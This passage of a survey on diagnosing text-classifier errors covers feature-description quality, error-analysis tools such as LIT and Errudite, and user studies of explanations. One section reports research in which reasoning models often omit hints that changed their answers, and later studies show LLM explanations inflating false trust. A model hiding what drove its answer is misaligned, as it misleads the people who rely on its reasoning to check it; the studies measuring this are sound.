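| Opening square bracket in a list | 7 | 22,541 |
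| Closing parenthesis followed by a full stop | 45,779 | 30 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | 78,205 | 10,209 |

A person who formats reviews like the first row could be falsely accused, and an AI system with different habits could escape detection. But formatting isn't automatically a shortcut, because it would be fair evidence if AI systems kept the same habit everywhere. Dugan and colleagues leave the decision to whoever audits the detector, whereas the 2025 comparison recommended removing all formatting features.

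The team also checked whether the features had the effects that the classifier assigned to them. An LLM rewrote documents to remove one described feature at a time, and the team compared the change in the logit with the feature's calculated importance. The rank correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 on peer reviews, but only 0.36 to 0.62 on the more varied texts. The rewrites also changed other features, a problem that UNMASK's edits share.

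Researchers have begun applying similar methods to reward models, which score an LLM's answers during training. *SAFER* (2025) looks for features whose strength differs between preferred and rejected answers in safety data, then has GPT-4o rate each one's relevance to safety. *SteerRM* (2026) compares pairs of answers that differ in format or style, finds the features that respond to format, and suppresses them when the model runs, without retraining it. Reward models are closer to the harder test requested in the forum post, since an answer's quality depends on much more than a few words.

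### When a feature has the wrong name

If a developer blames an error on a feature for "financial language", the explanation depends on that name being right. An LLM usually wrote the name, and often an LLM also checked it. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability experts examine this process for 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B. The experts saw texts that activated each feature, descriptions of it by three LLMs, and automatic scores for those descriptions, and sorted the features into five categories.

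| Category | Meaning | Source of the fault | Number of features, by expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The descriptions fit the texts | None | 7,319–8,403 |
| Noisy activation | The texts have nothing coherent in common | Autoencoder | 7,123–7,613 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Autoencoder | 18–57 |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | Describing LLM | 70–1,187 |
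| Missed context | The descriptions omit a shared topic or tone | Describing LLM | 243–731 |

The remedy depends on the source of the fault. A better prompt might fix a description that misses a prefix, but only a better autoencoder can replace a noisy feature with a meaningful one.

Incoherent splitting is easy to overlook because each feature's description can be accurate. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The problem appeared only when an expert compared the two. Such a split could also mislead someone testing for a cause. If two features divided the words for women in the biographies, setting one to zero would leave the classifier with the other, and gender would look less important than it was.

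The numbers in the table are rough. Each expert placed only 85 to 106 features in a final category by hand, and a program extended those judgements to the rest. To check the results, one of the researchers, assisted by Claude Opus 4.8, labelled 233 features. Against these labels, the experts' judgements averaged an F1 score of 0.60 to 0.65 across the categories, but the program's extensions averaged only 0.23 to 0.29. This probably explains some of the wide variation in the last two rows.

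The study gives better evidence about automatic scores. A rule that used only those scores caught 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well explained. The experts' sessions, including the extensions, caught between 67% and 87%. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature's description is accurate.

Descriptions of features, like descriptions of groups of errors, can also be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", an LLM will probably describe the feature as responding to "Tom", and a check on the same data will give that description a perfect score. When they informally tested some of their own descriptions by turning them into exact search patterns, about half were almost perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Before relying on a description,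 a developer can write new sentences that fit it, and some that nearly fit, and see which ones activate the feature.

### Does a model mention what changed its answer?

An LLM can explain its label in plain words, without any access to its activations. For example, it might cite the word "bad" as its reason for labeling "The film was not bad" negative. The reason sounds plausible, but it is also text the model generated, and the model could have generated the same text whatever had determined the label.

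Researchers test such accounts by adding a hint that points to a particular answer, then selecting the cases in which the hint influenced the model's response. In these cases, if the model's visible reasoning doesn't mention the hint, it has left out something that affected the answer.

*Lie to Me* (2026) did this with 12 models that write out their reasoning. In 69.7% of the 10,276 responses influenced by a hint, the model acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also differed between related models, and was 74.8% for R1, an older DeepSeek model.

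These percentages depend on how the researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement, so small differences between models mean little. The main figures come from an LLM judge, Sonnet. A second, two-stage procedure gave a higher rate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (97.6% instead of 89.9%) but a lower rate for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think (71.9% instead of 81.0%).

When a model's reasoning includes a cue, that is a useful lead for someone studying its errors, but a cue that goes unmentioned may still have caused the error. Suppose a cue in the prompt caused 20 of a classifier's errors. At the average rate, the cue would appear in the reasoning for about 14 of them. At the lowest rate, it would appear in about eight, and a developer who relied on the reasoning would underestimate the problem by more than half. Real shortcuts may be harder to detect this way than planted hints, because a hint points to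 an answer, while a model may use a habit such as putting double colons after headings without ever describing it.

### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to make these accounts more accurate by training models on answers that researchers can check. They keep the model under study, the target, unchanged and fine-tune a separate copy of it as the explainer. The explainer learns to answer three kinds of question:

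- What does this internal feature respond to?
- How would the output change if an activation from another text replaced this one?
- How would the answer change if this part of the input were missing?

For the second and third questions, the researchers got the correct answer by making the change and running the target again. The third question is the closest to explaining a misclassification. The researchers added a hint with a randomly chosen letter, such as "The answer is B", to multiple-choice questions, so a model that followed the hint would usually be wrong. The explainer had to predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be.

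Before training, Qwen3-8B did this poorly, predicting a change only 8.6% of the time although the team had aimed for a change in about half the cases. After training, it got both parts of the prediction right for 83.4% of questions. Llama-3.1-8B, trained in the same way to explain Qwen, scored 58.1%. When the target was Llama, Llama scored higher than Qwen, but by a smaller margin, 63.8% to 56.7%.

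Li and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access to their own workings. To ask about an internal feature of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B, they inserted the feature's direction into the explainer's input as if it were a word. An LLM judge then scored how closely the explainer's description matched an existing one, and the table converts these scores to a 0–100 scale. The results for internal features suggest that the explainer needs to resemble the target but does not necessarily have to be a copy of it.

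| Source of the description | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 |
| Trained Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five attempts | 40.1 |

The method did less well on Gemma's features. A trained copy of Gemma-2-9B scored 43, and a version of Gemma tuned to follow instructions scored 57.

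The existing descriptions are a weak standard, because an LLM wrote them and they have the faults that DECODE's experts found. Li and colleagues therefore examined 100 of the trained explainer's descriptions that had scored zero. They attributed only about 27% of these scores to errors by the explainer, about 44% to poor reference descriptions, and 11% to the judge. For example, one feature responds to phrases such as "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as marking contrasts, but the reference description was about computing terms.

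The remaining 18% were features active so rarely that there was little to learn from. The explainer was wrong about these too, so if they count, it was at fault in about 45% of the cases. The team also checked only the cases that scored zero, so it would have missed an explainer that scored well by repeating wrong reference descriptions. The 27% therefore shows that the scoring is unreliable, but not how accurate the explainer is overall. A second measure, which doesn't depend on matching the references, is more encouraging. It uses each description to predict where the feature will be active, and the explainer's descriptions scored slightly higher than the references, at 45.1 against 43.3.

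A trained explainer also answers only the question it is given. In the hint experiment, the researchers named the hint in the prompt and asked what would happen without it. A developer could ask whether a label depends on "not", but would first have to suspect that it does. Deleting a single suspected word and rerunning the classifier is simpler and more reliable than asking an explainer. An explainer could save time when there are thousands of possible causes, or when the test involves changing internal activations. Li and colleagues recommend checking an explainer's answers with direct experiments whenever the stakes are high.

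## Software for inspecting misclassifications

Developers can run most of the checks in the preceding sections with their own code, but that is slow. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) estimate in *The Language Interpretability Tool* that switching between tools or adapting a method from research code can take days.

Mayfield and Penstein-Rosé (2010), in *An Interactive Tool for Supporting Error Analysis for Text Mining*, report that in five years of teaching machine learning to students from many fields, they found error analysis the hardest skill to teach. In their tool, a student clicks on a cell of the confusion matrix, such as the positive reviews that the classifier labelled negative. The tool can compare these errors with the correctly labelled positive reviews and rank words by how much their average counts differ. It can also compare the errors with the correctly labelled negative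 reviews and rank words by how similar their average counts are. For example, if many of the errors contain "not bad", "not" should stand out in the first comparison, and "bad" should be among the similar words in the second.

About 30 students used the tool in one course. The instructor noticed that many more of them went beyond shallow observations than in earlier semesters, but this impression is the only evidence that the tool helped.

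### Explaining one prediction at a time

*AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit for models built with AllenNLP, a programming library for language research. The user enters a text and gets a heatmap from one of three gradient methods. The toolkit can also replace words until the prediction changes, or remove as many words as possible without changing it. In one example, a sentiment model wrongly predicted "positive" because of the phrase "tony hawk style".

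The toolkit addresses what in the model produced an error, but its heatmaps use gradient length, which has no sign, and explain only the predicted label, not its contrast with the reference label. Wallace and colleagues demonstrated the toolkit on examples but didn't test whether it helps people diagnose errors.

ELI5's *TextExplainer* addresses the same question for a wider range of classifiers. It needs only a text and a function that returns a probability for each label. By default, it applies LIME to 5,000 altered copies of the text. It then measures how well LIME's simple model imitates the classifier on further altered copies, using how often the two assign the same label and the KL divergence between their probabilities, which is 0 if they match perfectly.

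The tutorial tests these measures on a newsgroup post about kidney stones, using classifiers that work in different ways.

| Classifier | Explanation uses | Same label | KL divergence | Quality of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier based on words | Words | 0.99 | 0.02 | Plausible |
| Artificial rule: "medication" or an odd number of characters | Words | 0.79 | 0.33 | Misses the rule about length |
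| Topic classifier based on 4–5 characters at a time | Words | 0.92 | 0.02 | Looks sensible but uses the wrong units |
| The same | Characters, 5,000 copies | 0.56 | 0.22 | Very noisy |
| The same | Characters, 50,000 copies | 0.86 | 0.06 | Better, but still noisy |

Poor scores revealed the missing rule about length. But the KL divergence in the third row is as good as in the first, even though an explanation in whole words can't describe how the third row's classifier works. Scores alone can therefore justify rejecting an explanation, but not accepting one. The tutorial also recommends deleting the highlighted words. Deleting six words or parts of words from the post lowered the first classifier's probability for "medicine" from 0.995 to 0.376. These demonstrations all use one post, which the classifiers labelled correctly.

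### Analysing errors in groups

*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) is for people who already have a theory about a group of errors. Wu and colleagues looked at ten papers in which researchers had sorted errors by hand. The samples averaged about 86 errors and often covered less than 5% of the total. Errudite instead lets the user define a group with a precise query, such as a query for questions longer than 20 tokens, and finds every matching text, whether the model got it right or wrong. The user can then write a rule that edits the whole group and see which predictions change.

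Wu and colleagues tried this on BiDAF, a model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. Some researchers suspected that other names or numbers of the same type as the answer easily distracted it. Such distractions seemed to explain 192 errors, but the model's correct predictions made the theory less convincing.

| Questions | Exactly correct |
|---|---|
| All | 68% |
| The answer is an entity, such as a person or a date | 80% |
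| The passage also contains another entity of that type | 79% |
| BiDAF also chose an entity of the right type | 88% |

The second and third rows suggest that distractors do little harm overall. However, the second row includes all the questions in the third, so the comparison understates any difference between passages with and without distractors. Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrongly chosen entity with a meaningless symbol in all 192 cases. BiDAF then answered 91 correctly, gave a different wrong answer in 56 and chose the same place in the passage in 45. Distractors therefore probably caused many of these errors, even though BiDAF usually answers correctly when they are present.

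In a small user study of Errudite, ten people with experience of such models each found at least one insight in a 90-minute session, and they rated Errudite as much easier than their usual methods. The study had no comparison group, and the ratings are subjective. It gives stronger evidence that informal error categories are vague. Participants tried to reproduce a published category, "imprecise answer boundaries", and rated their own versions 4.8 out of 5 for accuracy, but those versions covered between 13.8% and 45.2% of BiDAF's errors.

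Errudite helps users find which texts a model gets wrong and what those texts have in common. Users can also edit texts to help test what the model depends on. But Errudite's interface is for question answering, and Wu and colleagues mention text classification only as a possible extension.

Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow presented Azimuth at a conference as a system demonstration. It supports only text classification. A developer loads a dataset and a classifier, and Azimuth provides heatmaps, searches for similar texts, measures of uncertainty, and robustness tests, which check whether small edits change the prediction. It also attaches "smart tags" to texts so that the developer can filter them. These features help answer the first three questions: which texts fail, what they share, and what the model relied on. The similar texts may also give hints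 about the training data.

Battogtokh, Davidescu and colleagues designed *SemLa* with language-processing experts for classifiers with many similar labels. A bank's classifier, for example, might have to separate "card not arrived" from "card not working". SemLa uses the model's representations of the texts to display them as a map, so a developer can see which labels overlap and compare the words and concepts in neighbouring groups. It mainly helps find what failing texts have in common and what the model uses to tell them apart. The evaluation consists of case studies and expert feedback, which can show that experts consider the tool useful but not that they diagnose more errors with it.

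With all three of these tools, a person has to notice or propose the pattern. SEAL, iSEA and PyPremise (the software library for PREMISE) instead search for groups automatically.

### A session in the Language Interpretability Tool

The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) covers all four questions to some extent. It runs in a web browser, and the developer connects a dataset and one or more models to it with a short Python script. Selecting texts in one panel updates the other panels.

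Take the invented test set of 1,000 reviews, in which the classifier makes 80 errors and mislabels 10 of the 12 reviews containing "not bad". A session might go like this:

1. **Filter by label.** The developer clicks on the confusion matrix cell for positive reviews that the classifier labelled negative, and reads them.
2. **Look for a shared property.** Ten of them contain "not bad". The developer searches the whole test set for the phrase and finds two more reviews, both classified correctly. LIT reports 17% accuracy on the 12 reviews, compared with 92% overall.
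3. **View the word scores.** For "The film was not bad", LIME shows both "not" and "bad" pushing towards "negative". This doesn't reveal whether the classifier can combine the two words.
4. **Edit the text.** The developer deletes "not" and runs the classifier again. If the probability of "positive" rises from 0.12 to 0.20, as in the original toy model, the classifier is treating "not" as a bad sign in itself. If it falls to 0.08, as in the second toy model, the classifier combines the words in the right direction but too weakly.
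5. **Save the finding as a test.** The developer saves the 12 reviews as a named slice. After retraining, the developer loads the old and new models side by side and compares their accuracy on it.

The search in step 2 has to cover correct predictions as well as errors. The saved slice is a weak test of the pattern because the pattern came from its errors. Newly collected reviews containing "not bad" would be a better test.

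Tenney and colleagues describe a real session on negation that began with correct predictions. They searched film-review sentences for "not" and found 56, and their BERT classifier had labelled them all correctly. For "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", the heatmap highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive, so the classifier was responding to the negation.

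That is good evidence about one sentence but weaker evidence about negation in general. A classifier that misclassified 5% of sentences with negation would still have about a 6% chance of making no errors on 56 of them. The search also missed contractions such as "wasn't", and a BERT classifier failed most of the CheckList sentences that ended with "but it wasn't".

Another case study used LIT to look for the source of an error in the training data. A summarisation model wrote that the cricketer Alastair Cook "was replaces as captain by former captain". LIT retrieved the 25 training texts with the most similar representations, in which "captain" appeared 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. The model may have picked up the phrase from such texts.

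LIT's heatmaps cover one text at a time. Bracamonte, Hidano and colleagues criticise this in *Feature-level Approach for the Evaluation of Text Classification Models* because it hides patterns across texts. Their prototype collects a word's scores from every text that contains it. For a film-review classifier with 88.9% accuracy, the prototype's plot showed that "women" usually pushed predictions towards "negative". Replacing "people" with "women" in one neutral sentence changed the prediction from positive to negative. This supports the finding, but the researchers report only one such replacement and tested the prototype only in two case studies of their own.

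### Which tools are still maintained?

Old research software often stops working as the libraries it depends on change, so a tool's maintenance matters as much as its features.

| Tool | Models supported | Main methods | Errors handled | Maintained in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenNLP Interpret | AllenNLP models | Gradients, word replacement and removal | Singly | No |
| TextExplainer | Any classifier that returns probabilities | LIME, measures of fit | Singly | Probably; several releases since March 2025 |
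| Errudite | Question answering | Queries, rules for editing | In groups | Unclear |
| Azimuth | Text classifiers | Heatmaps, similarity, uncertainty, robustness tests | Both | Apparently not |
| SemLa | Classifiers with many similar labels | Maps of texts, comparison of words and concepts | Both | Unclear |
| LIT | Most kinds of language model | Heatmaps, slices, edits, similar training texts | Both | Probably |

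AllenNLP's developers promised bug fixes only until 16 December 2022. They looked for someone to take over AllenNLP Interpret because "there is no alternative to it", although LIT already offered gradient heatmaps and one of Interpret's word-replacement methods. The following month they archived the code for the AllenNLP demo, which had displayed the heatmaps.

Azimuth's code had not changed for more than a year when it was last checked for an index of research software. It requires Python 3.9 and library versions from around 2022, so a developer may have trouble running it with a recent model. ELI5, by contrast, resumed releases in March 2025 after nearly three years without one.

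LIT comes from PAIR, Google's People + AI Research group, and now also handles images and tables. *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, the page that accompanies the code, describes it as under active development by a small team. PAIR's list of projects gives 20 February 2026 as LIT's last update, but several other projects have the same date, so this may have been routine housekeeping. PAIR has archived another of its tools, LLM Comparator, but not LIT.

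### Errors of prompted language models

Most of these tools were built before developers commonly classified texts by prompting an LLM. A prompted classifier's errors may come from its instructions. For example, a prompt that defines "negative" as "mentions a flaw" could lead the LLM to label a favourable review negative because it contains one complaint. The developer then needs to know which part of the prompt, as well as which words of the review, influenced the label.

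Version 1.3 of LIT, described in PAIR's *Releases*, lets developers use its prompt-debugging features with models including Gemini, Gemma, Llama and Mistral. These features include heatmaps over the prompt, which developers can use to find a suspect instruction, then rewrite it and run the prompt again. The heatmaps rely on gradients, so they suit open models such as Gemma better than closed ones such as Gemini.

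ELI5's documentation now includes a tutorial on displaying the probability of each token in an LLM's answer. A low probability for the label can point to a doubtful classification, but it doesn't show why the classification is doubtful. TextExplainer could help explain why if the LLM returned a probability for each label, but its default setting would require 5,000 LLM calls per text, or 400,000 calls to explain 80 errors.

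ErrorMap and ProbeLLM, both from 2026, can group a closed LLM's failures if its answers contain more than a label. If the answers contain only a label, a developer can still carry out every step of the LIT session except viewing the word scores, but step 4 would show only whether an edit changes the label.

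## Whether explanations help people find and fix errors

Most of the tools above come with demonstrations in which someone who knows the method finds a fault. Experiments with users are a harder test because they can show whether people do better with explanations than without.

### Explanation, feedback and update

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) describes debugging as a three-step loop that can run once or many times. A developer shows people explanations of a model, the people point out what is wrong with the explanations, and the developer uses this feedback to change the model.

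In text classification, people usually mark words that the model should ignore. The developer can then edit the weights directly, change the training data, or change how the model trains. Removing something a model has learned is easier than teaching it something new. In the toy sentiment model, for example, a user might object to the weight of −0.6 for "not". Setting it to zero would leave both negated sentences misclassified, because the model still couldn't combine "not" with the next word.

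The survey covers 15 studies, all in English. Ten used classifiers based on word counts, and only two used pretrained language models (BERT and RoBERTa). Four used simulated feedback instead of feedback from people. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also warn that corrections to individual predictions can together make the model worse overall.

### Repairs by crowd workers

Five of the 15 studies used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts full of shortcuts. The best known of the five is *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME. Its classifier sorted posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94.0% accuracy on the test set, but only 57.3% on 1,638 web pages about the same subjects, because it had learned from message headers and authors' names. After the researchers removed many such features by hand, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the test set but rose to 69.0% on the web pages,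 so the classifier with the higher benchmark score was the worse one.

The researchers then asked crowd workers with no training in machine learning to repair the original classifier. Each worker saw ten posts, each with ten words that LIME rated as important, and marked words to delete from the training data. In the first round, ten workers produced ten retrained classifiers. Five new workers reviewed each of those, which gave 50 classifiers, and a third round gave 250. Average accuracy on the web pages rose with each round, although the workers never saw those pages. A round took 3.6 minutes on average.

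The choice of posts mattered too. If W_ij is the LIME score of word j in post i, the word's overall importance is

I_j = √(Σ_i |W_ij|).

At each step, the program picked the post that added the most importance from words not yet covered. This worked better than picking posts at random, and led workers to remove about 200 words over the three rounds rather than 157.

The experiment shows that non-experts can use LIME to improve a classifier, but not how much LIME contributed, because no group tried the repair without explanations. The faults were also easy. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite the criticism that simple text processing, such as deleting punctuation and names, could remove many of the faults in such studies.

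### Switching off learned features

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, asked people to judge a neural network's internal features instead of single words. Their classifiers were convolutional networks, which look for short phrases, and each had 30 features. For each feature, ten crowd workers saw a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most and said which label, if any, the phrases suggested. If the majority disagreed with the way the model used the feature, the researchers switched it off:

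p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b).

Here f contains the strengths of the features, and W contains their weights for each label. Q is a table with zeros for disabled features and ones elsewhere, and it multiplies W entry by entry. The researchers then retrained the last layer.

| Task | Who judged the features | Disabled, out of 30 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse, from biographies | Crowd | 11.3 | Gender gap in false positives fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and in false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149 |
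| Abusive language | Crowd | 12 | Gender bias increased |
| Abusive language | One annotator, disabling everything with gendered words | 18 | Gender bias fell on most measures; F1 fell by up to 4% |
| Christianity or atheism | Crowd | 14.3 | F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages |
| Sentiment, trained on clothing reviews | Crowd | 6 | Small average gain on reviews of music, restaurants and mixed products |

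In the survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni write that FIND worked better on significant faults, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than on less obvious ones, such as a change of product type. The gain on product reviews was small, as they say, but the crowd's feedback made the gender bias worse. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible", and the workers kept them because the phrases were abusive. The bias fell only when one annotator followed a rule that specified the problem in advance.

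The method also takes more work on larger models, because BERT has 768 features at the equivalent layer. A single feature can respond to several patterns, some useful and some harmful. SHIFT later applied the same idea to the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are usually easier to interpret.

### Debugging pretrained models

Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022), in *XMD*, built the whole loop into a web tool for pretrained language models. The user sees a heatmap and clicks on a word to raise or lower its importance, either in one text or throughout the dataset. The tool then retrains the model to minimise

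L = L_task + L_ER.

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second penalises the distance between the model's attributions and the user's target values, which are 0 for a word to ignore and 1 for a word to use.

For a sentiment model trained on SST, feedback on single texts raised accuracy from 93.4% to as much as 94.7% on similar texts. On a different set of film reviews, it rose from 82.0% to 94.5%. Results for hate speech were less consistent. Lee and colleagues penalized the model for relying on the names of groups, such as "muslims", and accuracy on one outside dataset changed by between −5.2 and +3.4 points, depending on the form of the penalty and which training texts they applied it to.

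However, Lee and colleagues took this feedback from existing sources, not from people using the tool. For sentiment, they used words that annotators had already marked as reasons for the correct label, and for hate speech, they used a ready-made list of group names. The gains show that good feedback can help, but not whether people will give good feedback after looking at a heatmap. The only test with people measured speed. Two graduate students needed about 60 seconds per text with XMD, compared with 110 seconds when they marked the important words from scratch.

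XMD also asks for feedback on a single text only if the model classified it correctly. Its heatmap explains the predicted label, while the feedback concerns the reference label. XMD can therefore correct a shortcut that led the model to a right answer, which may prevent errors on other texts, but users don't work on the texts the model got wrong.

Other recent work also relies little on human feedback. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) replaces the human teacher in most experiments with a neural network trained on data without the shortcut. It also includes a control that would be useful for text, a "random teacher" that accepts or rejects edited images by chance. If random feedback improved the model just as much, the gain would come from the extra training images rather than the teacher's judgement. For text, Ravuru and Srivastava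 have an LLM propose the shortcuts before retraining.

### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

The crowd workers in the newsgroup study knew they were supposed to find misleading words, but developers often don't know whether a classifier relies on a shortcut. Two studies of image classifiers, led by Julius Adebayo, tested whether explanations help in that situation.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 54 people played quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. One model had learned to rely on the background. Most participants said its heatmaps didn't highlight what they had expected, but some recommended it anyway. Its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 with three kinds of heatmap, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model.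 Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues repeated the task with 200 people and warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

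| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Model with shortcut, no warning | Model with shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, each kind of explanation lowered the rating of the faulty model from 4 only to 3, the middle of the scale. The rating fell below 3 only when participants had both a warning and concept scores. These scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept that someone has defined beforehand, such as a striped pattern, so people can't use them to find a shortcut that nobody has thought to test.

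Heatmaps can also wrongly suggest that a model relies on a feature it ignores. In one test, the researchers added a small tag to pictures of dogs. A simple gradient heatmap matched the tag's position with a similarity of 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a model that ignored it.

*Why Should I Trust You?* reports a more encouraging result. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible clue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. But the ten pictures included two revealing errors, a wolf without snow and a husky with it. The students also saw the pictures twice, and no comparison group saw them twice without explanations.

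*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut. Even if the explanations differ measurably, a developer with only one model may not notice anything unusual.

None of these experiments used text. The closest equivalent with text is the planted-shortcut study by Bastings and colleagues, which tested attribution methods but not people. An out-of-place word might be easier to notice than a blurred background, the shortcut Adebayo's team found hardest to detect.

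### When explanations make wrong answers persuasive

People who use a classifier's predictions, by contrast, have to decide whether each one is right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help them do this, using beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law school admission test. Earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate, but in those studies the AI would have done better alone. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, people with AI help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. In such a study, explanations can look helpful just by persuading people to follow the AI, which is more accurate than they are.

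Bansal and colleagues therefore chose texts on which the AI was about as accurate as people. For each set of reviews, about 100 crowd workers per condition classified 50 texts, 8 of which the AI got wrong. All the assisted groups saw the AI's label and its confidence, and some also saw highlighted words chosen by LIME.

On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People scored 89% when they saw the AI's label and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted evidence for the label. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. Highlighting evidence for the AI's answer tended to help when the answer was right, but on beer reviews and law questions it made people less accurate when the answer was wrong.

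Book reviews were an exception, where explanations of the predicted label raised accuracy on the AI's errors by 5%. People could easily recognise most of those errors, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants had learned to rely on the AI less.

The team also tried highlighting evidence for both labels when the AI was unsure, and having a researcher choose the highlighted passages. Neither change significantly improved accuracy. But on beer reviews, 70% of people who saw both changes together called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the label and confidence.

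*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for these results. It reanalysed sentiment data from this kind of experiment and calculated that the explanations could add almost nothing to what people already knew. The exception was explanations of the predicted label on book reviews, the condition in which people had caught more errors. Explanations could add more in detecting deceptive texts, which people find hard to judge unaided.

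### Newer studies with language models

LLMs can generate fluent arguments for their answers, which might make errors easier or harder to spot. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. The 25 participants in each condition had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight LLM answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

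| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

According to the abstract, reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not the answers are right. The table supports this only weakly, because people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but almost the same number of wrong ones.

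Arguments on both sides look most useful for catching errors, but the evidence is weak. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers per condition, a gap like that between 54.2% and 46.9% would arise by chance about three times in ten. Participants' own opinions were a poor guide to which arguments helped, since they rated the one-sided arguments helpful most often, in 83% of cases, but also accepted wrong answers most often when shown them.

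A small study found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, one participant said, "I could spot errors in the AI's logic", while another found some explanations contradictory. These comments don't show how many errors people caught.

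Better explanations can sometimes help people recognise errors. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared two ways of choosing similar examples to explain a classifier's prediction. People gave misclassifications an average correctness rating of 2.83 when they saw ordinary nearest neighbours, and 2.49 when they saw examples chosen by the new method. Ratings of correct predictions hardly changed. The comparison shows that the choice of examples matters, but it doesn't show how well people would have done without examples.

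### Do these experiments test the right thing?

One objection is that the tasks are artificial. In the repair studies, this probably makes explanations look better than they are, because headers and names are easy to spot. In the detection studies, it may make them look worse, because participants had to judge an unfamiliar model from a few pictures and could not edit a picture and try again. A developer could follow up a strange heatmap with further tests.

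Another objection is that researchers often measure the wrong outcome. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) argues for testing explanations on the tasks people want them for, including debugging. Bansal's participants had to decide whether to believe a predicted label. A developer studying misclassifications already knows that the predicted label differs from the reference, so accepting a wrong prediction isn't the main danger. Results for verbal descriptions of failures also varied with the outcome measured. They didn't improve joint accuracy in one study, but they helped people predict an LLM's errors in a later one.

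This reply limits what we can conclude about debugging from the reliance studies, but a developer can still accept a plausible but false explanation of why the label is wrong. The participants who became much more confident about GPT-4's behaviour, but barely more accurate, show why this is a concern.

Defenders can also say that explanations are for testing a hypothesis rather than discovering one. This fits the advice of Adebayo and colleagues, who recommend checking a suspected shortcut by taking inputs that contain it and computing the heatmap for the label it favours. It also fits FIND's results on abusive language, where the repair worked once the annotator knew what to look for. But because of the false alarms, a heatmap alone can't confirm the suspicion, so a developer would still need to edit the text.

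### A benchmark with planted faults

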